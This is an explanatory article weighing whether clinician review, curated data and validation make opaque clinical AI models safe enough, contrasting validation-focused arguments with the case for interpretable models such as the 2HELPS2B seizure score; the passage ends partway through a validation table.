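# Whether clinician review, curated data and validation can make opaque clinical AI models safe enough

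## Opaque clinical models and the three proposed safeguards

Clinical AI models are computer programs that take in data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or the text of a medical record, and produce something for use in care, such as a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a draft letter. Developers build most of them by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of past examples. Many of the resulting models are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs, even with full access to the model.

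One proposal is to accept that clinical AI models are opaque and rely on three safeguards. A clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient, developers choose and clean the data carefully, and researchers test the model rigorously before hospitals depend on it. Some critics would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. Others think the reviewing clinician is the weak point. The question is whether the three safeguards together can make an opaque model safe enough to use on patients, and for which uses.

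### How a model comes to be opaque

Image classifiers are the most familiar opaque clinical models. In 2016 a team at Google published a deep neural network trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, the network found over 96% of the cases that needed referral in two independent sets of images. Such a network computes a grade by passing the pixel values through many layers of multiplication and addition. Anyone with the model file can read every parameter, but no single parameter corresponds to a haemorrhage or a swollen vessel, so reading them does not explain the grade. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, contrasts this with a surgeon who can explain advice against an operation by citing the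 patient's age, the shape of the aneurysm and the estimated risk of rupture.

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American record-software company Epic Systems, uses hospital records to estimate which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The first, from 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. A person who had the weights could work through it by hand, but the model was proprietary. The 2022 version adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses 66 features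 and produces a new score every 15 minutes. A person can follow any one tree without understanding the total. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) applies the term "black box" to both secret and complicated models. Secrecy and complexity need different remedies, because publishing the weights would have opened the 2018 model to inspection, but the 2022 model would stay opaque even if it were published.

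Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text piece by piece from statistical patterns in their training data. In medicine, some draft documents and others give advice. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians edited discharge summaries and referral letters that a language model had written. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an advice tool built on GPT-4 at Penda Health, a chain of outpatient clinics in Kenya. A button in the record system sends parts of the record to the tool, which returns comments on possible diagnoses, gaps in the examination and treatment. A language model can give a fluent answer when a user asks for its reasons, but the same opaque process produces that answer, so it may not match how the original advice arose.

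*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, where experts cannot say why a given input led to a given output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. Inference opacity is a problem for the clinician reviewing an output, while training opacity is a problem for whoever prepares the data, because nobody can tell from a dataset what a model will learn from it.

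### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. One example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. A nurse assigns points for abnormal breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, then adds them up. A simple score may perform better or worse than a complex one. Across 362,926 patient encounters, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* found that NEWS outperformed two AI scores and that a third, built from boosted trees, outperformed NEWS. Interpretable models can also take forms other than a points table. Rudin includes models that use few variables, models that compare a case with known cases, and models whose form obeys medical knowledge, for example by never letting the predicted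 risk fall as a harmful measurement rises.

A post hoc explanation accounts for an opaque model's output afterwards, without changing the model. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. SHAP divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the patient's variables. Rudin objects to such methods partly on logical grounds, arguing that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation can also agree with the model's outputs while using different features. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the explanations are approximations but defend them as practical aids that can help a clinician judge an output.

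Writers define "interpretability" and "explainability" in different ways. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reserves "interpretability" for a model's overall behaviour and "explainability" for the reasons behind a single prediction. This usage can blur the difference between a model that people can understand and an opaque model with explanations added.

### What each safeguard is meant to catch

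Clinician review is meant to catch individual wrong outputs. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for a cancer flagged on a radiograph, a sepsis warning or a drafted message. The errors to look for depend on the model. For AI-drafted visit notes, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had physicians check for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias. A clinician may also know something that isn't in the database, such as what the patient said that morning. Rudin points out that opacity makes such knowledge harder to use, because a person who cannot see what a score already includes cannot tell how far to adjust it. AHRQ adds that this approach assumes reviewers are effective and consistent. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an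 automated recommendation against other available evidence, test that assumption.

Data curation means choosing, labelling, cleaning and documenting the data used to train and test a model. It mainly targets shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical connection to the disease. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* reports that Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a pneumonia detector relied on hospital-specific marks on X-rays. The same review describes a risk model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications, because the data did not account for the aggressive treatment such patients usually receive. Every entry in those records could have been accurate, so a curator would have needed to know how the data came about to spot the problem. Labels can also be misleading. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System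 to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) gives the example of plasma cells in bone marrow. Experienced pathologists disagree about borderline cells, and a majority vote gives each cell a single label that doesn't show the disagreement.

Validation tests the finished model. Internal validation uses patients whom the developers held back from the training data. External validation uses patients from places or times that played no part in development, so it can expose dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. Wong and colleagues tested the newer Epic model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 on the 100-point scale in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site's copy had already been tuned on that site's past patients. A hospital can also run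 a model silently, logging its outputs without showing them to staff. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend this for checking local accuracy, but note that it cannot show whether patients fare better once clinicians act on the outputs.

### Measures of accuracy

Validation studies report several standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the patients tested.

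Suppose that 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that a model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The 5% of healthy patients who trigger a false alarm outnumber the sick because there are 99 healthy patients for each sick one. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, since a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 99% of patients while missing every sick one.

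Real figures look similar. At the three hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations, and the Epic model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity at an alert threshold of 25. The positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. It fell to about 4% when the researchers assessed predictions throughout each stay instead of using only the peak score. When a condition is more common, a larger share of alarms is true. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* tested a retinal model on people with diabetes, 23.8% of whom had more than mild retinopathy, and measured 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. Those figures imply that about 75% of alarms were true, but at 1% prevalence the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 9%.

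A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. In Gitau's example, it is correct in about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, and a clinician cannot detect this from any single output. Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. An Epic score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis, although a busy reader could easily take it that way.

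### Ways of dividing the work

The way a clinician and a model divide the work determines which of the model's errors a person could notice. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, therefore treats the workflow as part of the intervention. The order of steps also matters, because a pathologist who reads the slide before seeing the model's output has an independent view to compare with it.

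When clinicians sign off on each output, as in the Kyoto trial, they see everything the model produces and can accept, change or reject it. In that trial, editing a drafted discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more, so the trial did not establish that editing saves time. Sign-off protects patients less when the model issues alerts. A clinician who checks all 585 alarms in the table can dismiss the false ones, but this does not identify the 10 patients the model missed.

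A model can instead act as a second reader. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, the model supplied one of two independent readings of each retinal photograph, and arbitration settled disagreements. An error gets through when both readers make the same mistake, so the protection depends on how often the clinician and the model fail on the same cases, known as error overlap.

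In triage, the model sorts the cases, and staff may choose to read the urgent ones first or skip images marked as normal. A diseased eye that the model marks as normal is therefore the least likely to get a second look. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes this choice as a trade-off between missed positives and reduced workload.

Some programmes have the model check the clinician's work. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the usual two human readers assessed every mammogram without seeing the model's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the model flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. Language models can do a similar job in general practice. The system in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary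 care* raised red alerts for serious concerns about a clinician's plan. If such a model misses a problem, the patient still gets ordinary care, provided that clinicians have not become less careful because they expect a warning. The more direct danger is that a clinician follows a wrong alert.

Autonomous use removes the clinician from the individual case. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the retinal system LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, for autonomous use in 2018, and *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* states that the system makes the diagnosis without human oversight. Other schemes introduce autonomy in stages. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions under a state pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) sets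 out three phases: a physician approves every renewal, then reviews each one soon after it goes out, then clinicians check only a random sample. The division wrote the letter after 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged it to suspend the pilot. It declined, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Utah has since approved a second pilot, in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

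Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which examines performance over many cases to prevent later harm. A sampled audit is systemic oversight, so it does a different job from sign-off. It may reveal that a model has begun to fail, but it usually comes too late for the patients in the sample and leaves errors outside the sample undiscovered. Poursoltan and colleagues warn against treating full automation as the natural endpoint, and expect review before action to remain the right arrangement for many applications.

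### The arithmetic of review

Whether sign-off reduces errors depends on two habits of the reviewer. Suppose that the model errs at rate *e*. The clinician corrects a share *d* of those errors, the detection rate, and also overturns a share *f* of the outputs that were correct, the false overrides. After review the error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the model's errors that the clinician misses, and the second is the errors that the clinician introduces. Suppose a clinician catches half of the model's errors (*d* = 50%) and wrongly overturns one correct output in fifty (*f* = 2%). If the model errs on 5% of 10,000 cases, 250 of its 500 errors remain and the clinician adds 190, so review lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.4%. If the model errs on only 2% of cases, 100 of its 200 errors remain and the clinician adds 196, so review raises the error rate from 2% to about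 3%.

Review lowers the error rate only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. For this clinician, the break-even point is a model error rate of about 3.8%. If a model errs on 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of the errors must wrongly override fewer than roughly 0.5% of its correct outputs to lower the error rate. The formula only counts errors removed and errors added, so it also applies outside medicine. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) proves a slightly fuller version, which separates noticing an error from repairing it, for automated checking of chemistry claims. In its example, checking was predicted to cut the error rate from 22% to 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. The rate fell because the checker caught 82% of errors, repaired nearly all of those and introduced very few new ones.

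Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not solve the problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) analyzes checking with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell right from wrong outputs separately from their readiness to object. On the theory's standard assumptions, if the clinician above caught 80% of errors only by objecting more readily, false overrides would rise from 2% to about 11% of correct outputs. If the model errs on 5% of cases, the final error rate would then be nearly 12%. A hospital that counts only the errors its clinicians catch would record this as an improvement. Disagreement with the model is also weak evidence that the model is wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of hospital quality measures in which human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies between AI and human abstractors.

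Two simplifications limit what the formula can show. It holds *d* and *f* fixed, but AHRQ warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model is rarely wrong. It also gives every error the same weight, although a missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary blood test are very different harms.

The formula also omits how often clinicians err without the model. An error rate of 4.4% after review is an improvement if unaided clinicians get 8% of the same cases wrong, but it is worse if they get 3% wrong. For a person with diabetes who would otherwise have no eye examination, the relevant comparison is with no diagnosis. "Safe enough" therefore needs a comparator, which might be the unaided clinician, an interpretable model, the same model without review, or no service, and choosing among them is partly an ethical decision.

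## The case for validated opaque models under clinician review

Defenders hold that clinicians may rely on a model nobody can follow if researchers have shown how well it does the job in question. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View and defines it as the position that a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output once the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Many ethicists support this view. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers and found that 27 rejected a general requirement for explainability, while 17 supported one.

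### London's argument

Much of this literature goes back to a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, credit it with founding one of the two main camps in the debate, the reliabilists, who put demonstrated accuracy ahead of explanation.

London starts from the expectation that experts can justify their advice. A structural engineer, for example, can explain why a bridge will stand by citing the loads, materials and site, but deep learning offers no comparable explanation. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) lists the three properties that London attributes to deep learning: it finds associations instead of causes, it does not start from a theory of the disease, and people cannot follow its workings.

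London replies that much of medicine has the same three properties. Engineers can explain bridges because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely do. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and researchers still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque models, but calls London's reply the best objection to its position.

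Even where medicine has causal theories, they are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials proved them wrong. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers on a similar case, in which drugs meant to prevent abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths from those rhythms.

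A clinician's judgement can be opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the relevant trials, the clinician adjusts the treatment from experience and may be unable to say which features of the case mattered. Researchers can at least run an AI model on thousands of past cases and count its errors.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, demonstrated reliability matters more than an explanation. Insisting on a simpler model may harm patients in these cases, because a less accurate model misses more disease or leads to more tests on healthy people.

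Blackman and Veerapen give this last point a mathematical form. Let *A*(*m*) be the accuracy of model *m* on future patients, *M* the set of all models that could do a task, and *I* the interpretable ones among them. Since *I* is part of *M*,

max *A*(*m*) over *I* ≤ max *A*(*m*) over *M*

so the best interpretable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it. The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible models, and developers cannot know whether they have found those. They choose whichever model scored best on a limited sample, and a complex model can score well by fitting the quirks of that sample. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular interpretable model may beat a particular opaque one. The size of any advantage is therefore something to measure for each task, as the mixed results of the AI early warning scores against NEWS suggest.

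London's conclusion also covers only stated uses. He discusses the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated such patients aggressively. In his reading, the model correctly predicted who was likely to die under standard care, which was all its data could support. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who could do without intensive care. His remedy is to specify what a model is for, much as a drug's label lists its indications, to test it for that use and to discourage others. He also wants developers to find the conditions in which accuracy breaks down, and he calls for prospective trials against standard care before deployment and audits afterwards, so one accuracy study is not enough to meet his standard. The remedy depends on somebody noticing that the data and the intended use do not match, which defenders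 of interpretable models say is easier when people can read the model.

### The 2021 papers on post hoc explanations

Two papers in 2021 attacked a popular compromise, which was to allow opaque models as long as a second method explained their outputs.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explainability methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to those goals, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. In a passage that Holm quotes, they ask for testing across "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients fare better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately.

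Holm describes one way an explanation can fail, the "interpretability gap". A heat map may highlight the lower part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of a rib or a tube. The clinician has to work out which, and will probably assume it was whatever they consider important. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept this point for images but not for health records, where each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, a clinician can consider whether that makes sense.

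Ghassemi would still use explanations outside the consultation, to audit models for flaws and bias, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave in 2020. She thinks clinicians need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population its training data came from.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues trace the problem to how these explanation methods typically work. A second algorithm with a simple form, such as a weighted sum, learns to imitate the opaque model. It learns from the model's predictions rather than the original patient data, so the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with how the model made a prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because clinicians believe they understand the model better when they do not. Changing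 a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and a misleading explanation can misdirect investigators after a mistake.

Another drawback of a legal requirement is that regulators would have to reject complex models that a simple approximation could not explain well. Babic and colleagues expect this to matter little for predictions from a few well-defined variables but a good deal for medical images and genetic sequences. They want regulators to consider how a model performs when its intended users use it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Hatherley and colleagues reply that even an approximate explanation can help users predict how a model will respond to different inputs.

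Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a model's estimates of kidney damage determined who received one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the outset, even a less accurate one, because people are owed a fair procedure with reasons known in advance. Their case for opaque models applies to tasks where accuracy matters most, such as detecting abnormal heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram.

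Defenders of opaque models must also rely on the models' advantage in accuracy, because the failings of post hoc explanations can be used to argue for either side. Freyer and colleagues found writers who agree about those failings and conclude that hospitals should use only interpretable models.

### What each safeguard contributes

Data curation limits the faults a model learns. Curators can remove bad labels and known shortcuts and add data from patients in groups with too few examples, but they cannot know that they have found every fault.

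Validation can measure the remaining faults even if no one understands them. A pneumonia detector that relies on one hospital's marks will perform worse at a hospital that uses different marks, whether or not researchers know why. Much of the proposal's appeal is that people can judge a model's safety by counting its errors.

Validation gives error rates for groups of patients, but a clinician has to treat one person. The reviewing clinician can notice when that patient differs from the people in the validation study. The clinician also has to decide how to act on a correct prediction, because the prediction does not determine the right treatment. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms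 because antibiotics have side effects.

In the formula for the error rate after review, curation lowers the model's error rate *e*, validation estimates it, and the detection rate *d* and false override rate *f* depend on the clinician's habits. Suppose validation finds errors in 5% of all cases but in 15% of cases among the tenth of patients who have had earlier surgery. The rate among the other patients is then about 3.9%. A clinician who catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs would cut the rate in the surgery group to 9.2% but leave the rate among the others at about 3.9%. A hospital with these figures could concentrate review on patients with earlier surgery, or stop using the model for them.

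The combined benefit of the safeguards is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. With the same clinician, each percentage point that curation cuts from the model's error rate lowers the rate after review by only about half a point (1 − *d* − *f* = 0.48), mainly because the clinician would have caught half of those errors anyway.

### How much weight review must bear

Defenders of opaque models disagree about how much the models need clinician review. London relies mainly on validation. When he calls for prospective trials, he cites the pivotal trial of the retinal system that diagnoses without a clinician, so he evidently does not think a clinician must sign off on every case.

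Babic and colleagues argue that researchers should test the clinician together with the model. A trial with the intended users measures how well the model and clinician perform together, including any errors that the clinician misses or introduces. The result applies to clinicians who work as those in the trial did, and may not apply to a busier or less experienced team.

Durán and Jongsma would keep a human in the loop even if the model were highly reliable. They argue that reliability justifies a physician in believing an output but not yet in acting on it. The grounds for belief include tests against known results, robustness checks, the system's track record and expert judgement. To act on the output, the physician must also judge which risks are acceptable and what the patient wants. On this account, the clinician's main job is to interpret outputs and weigh values, which a clinician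 could do well while catching few of the model's mistakes.

Blackman and Veerapen rely most heavily on clinician review. They accept opaque models in workflows with a human in the loop, but think that fairness and European fundamental rights rule out autonomous ones. They also argue that a clinician can manage without an explanation when a model recommends a treatment. A clinician who has other information about the case can weigh the output alongside it. One who has none could not check an explanation either, so the decision has to rest on the evidence for the model's accuracy anyway. The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a clinician with other information still needs to know whether the model has already taken it into account, which is Rudin's point about adjusting an opaque score.

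Blackman and Veerapen also cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this research to dispute the claim that explanations let clinicians correct a model's errors, but it counts equally against clinician review, which their own conclusion depends on. Ghassemi's research also counts against clinician review. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, yet it influenced their decisions just as much.

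### The comparison with drugs

Much of the case for the proposal rests on a comparison with drug testing. Babic and colleagues think clinicians could trust a model on the same basis as a drug. They note that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, and trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts have scrutinised it. *Lost in digitalization* uses the name "proof is in the pudding" for the wider argument that the opacity of AI is not fundamentally new.

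Ratti and Zuchowski argue that drugs and models share the three properties on London's list, but that those properties do not imply that a trial will reveal whether a product is reliable. Medical researchers learned from experience that randomised trials can manage the risks of drugs whose mechanism is unknown. The similarity gives researchers a reason to try the same strategy on models, but they still have to find out whether it works.

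One reason for doubt is that a drug's chemistry stays constant. A lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital and every year. Patients differ in how they respond, and bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, but the product itself does not change. With a model, several things can change after the trial:

- **Inputs.** Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic's example of a retinal model that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. Poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. Ratti and Zuchowski repeat another example, a model that learns to recognise COVID-19 from its early symptoms and loses accuracy as the virus mutates and the symptoms change.
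- **Software.** *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* explains that companies often release opaque models in "locked" form, so that the same input always gives the same output. An "adaptive" model goes on learning from new data, and the version in use may no longer be the one that researchers tested. Locking prevents this but does not protect a model from changes in its inputs.
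- **Users.** A tablet acts on the body directly, whereas most clinical models affect patients only through what clinicians do with the output. Staff who come to trust a model more, or who start to ignore its alerts, change its effect without anyone touching the software.

A second reason for doubt is that accuracy studies provide weaker evidence than randomised trials. A randomised trial shows that a drug causes an improvement, even if nobody knows how, while an accuracy study shows only that a model's outputs agree with a set of labels. The comparison with drugs is closest where researchers have randomised patients to care with or without a model, as in a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Such evidence was uncommon when the view took shape. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through a route that requires similarity to an existing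 device but usually no clinical trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021) welcomes calls for more trials but warns that trials of AI raise their own methodological problems.

Some critics reject the comparison with drugs even for a well-tested model. One critic, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, points out that doctors know which factors they weighed when they prescribed lithium, and can withhold it if few trial participants shared the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can also compare the patient with the model's training population. That works for age and ethnicity if the developers publish those figures, but not for a feature nobody recorded, such as the make of the scanner. Cinà and colleagues prefer a comparison with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because people need to control how the machines can fail.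 They add that medicine should fill the gaps in its understanding of how drugs work, and that those gaps are a poor precedent for accepting new ones.

Defenders can respond to the problem of change by monitoring models after release. Drug trials miss rare harms too, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, and London asks for continued audits of models. In some respects a model is easier to monitor than a drug. A hospital can log every input and output, and before installing an update it can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, whereas two drugs can't be tested on the same past patients. The FDA has begun to plan for products that change, and *Trust in Medical AI* describes a framework under which AI products can keep improving while strict safeguards remain in place.

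Monitoring answers the objection only where hospitals find out soon enough whether the model was right. If a model wrongly clears a patient and nobody orders another test, the error may go unrecorded for years.

### What the proposal assumes

The proposal depends on several factual assumptions, and its defenders do not all need every one.

- The opaque model is more accurate than the best available interpretable model for the same use. Otherwise hospitals gain nothing by accepting opacity.
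- Curators can find the most harmful faults in the data without seeing what the model has learned.
- The patients in validation studies resemble those who will meet the model later, and each important group is large enough to reveal a problem. If a model makes no errors on 100 patients from a minority group, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
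- Greater accuracy leads to better care. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen objects that it may not, because people respond differently to a model's outputs than to their own judgements.
- Clinicians notice enough of the model's errors, rarely overturn its correct outputs, and keep this up after months of seeing it succeed. Blackman and Veerapen's version needs this assumption most. London's can survive without it if the model performs well enough alone.
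- The clinician and the model tend to fail on different cases.
- Performance stays close to what the validation studies found, or monitoring detects a decline before it harms many patients.

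## The case for models whose reasoning can be inspected

Critics of the proposal agree that validation matters but deny that it is enough. Clinicians cannot use an error rate to tell whether a particular output is wrong, nor can hospitals use it to find out why a model has started to fail. The critics want people to be able to see how a model reaches its outputs. Some would insist on interpretable models wherever possible, while others would accept opaque models with good explanations.

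### Rudin's argument

Rudin rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that a model must be complex to be accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, that is, tables of variables with a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When researchers have prepared these variables well, she argues, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

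Her own example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance far more by reading its models to find faults in the data, then correcting them. Its most accurate models used few variables. Interpretability can therefore raise accuracy by letting developers see what to fix.

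Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Take all the models whose error on a dataset is within a small margin *ε* of the best one:

*R*(*ε*) = { *f* : error(*f*) ≤ error(best) + *ε* }

Rudin calls the set of models that perform within *ε* of the best one the Rashomon set. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that the set is large. A large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can follow. If it does, Blackman and Veerapen's inequality still holds, but the best interpretable model falls short of the best model overall by no more than *ε*. This is a conjecture about what usually happens, and Rudin warns that accurate interpretable models may be hard to find. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable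 model.

Complex models also give staff more chances to make data-entry errors. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). If the form had six entries, about 6% would. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

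Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. London's objection to simpler models does not apply here, because this rule never requires accepting a less accurate model.

### A points score for seizure risk

The 2HELPS2B score shows how a clinician can use and check an interpretable model. Critically ill patients often have seizures, and more than 75% of the time doctors cannot detect them by watching the patient, according to the University of Wisconsin's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*. An electroencephalogram (EEG) can reveal these seizures by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. But continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals have to decide whom to monitor and for how long.

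Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, created the score to help with this decision, and Rudin was a member of the team. A machine-learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and their points from 5,427 recordings. As Rudin describes it, RiskSLIM looks for whole-number points that minimise

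average prediction loss + *λ* × (number of items used)

The loss grows as predicted risks differ more from patients' actual outcomes. *λ* sets how much fit the developers will give up to remove one item. The resulting score resembles one a physician might have devised by hand.

Suppose a patient had a seizure last year. The only notable finding in the first hour of EEG is generalised rhythmic delta activity, with slow waves repeating 2.5 times a second across both sides of the brain. A junior doctor fills in the form as follows, and a colleague then corrects it.

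| Item | Points available | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Past seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 per second, except generalised rhythmic delta activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 | 0 | 0 |
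| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a pattern in the row above | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be related to seizures | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The colleague asks which pattern the frequency point was given for and finds that it was generalised rhythmic delta activity, the one pattern the rule excludes. The frequency of this pattern is not associated with seizure risk. Removing the point lowers the predicted risk from 27% to 12% and the recommended minimum monitoring from 24 hours to 12. An opaque model given the same wrong entry might also have overestimated the risk, but its output would not have shown which entry was responsible.

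Copying the score can also introduce errors. Vera Health's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online reference page, appears to give one point for the brief rhythmic bursts instead of two. *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* reports that 69% of patients with these bursts had seizures, which explains the higher weight. A patient with the bursts and no other risk factor would score 1 on the online version and 2 on the published one, which again changes the recommended monitoring. Anyone can find the discrepancy by comparing the two tables.

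The form also shows what the score leaves out, so a clinician worried about a patient's coma can see that coma earns no points. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, found no significant association between coma at the start of the recording and later seizures, so the clinician has little reason to raise the risk estimate.

The same study tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres.

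| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted seizure risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Observed in new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

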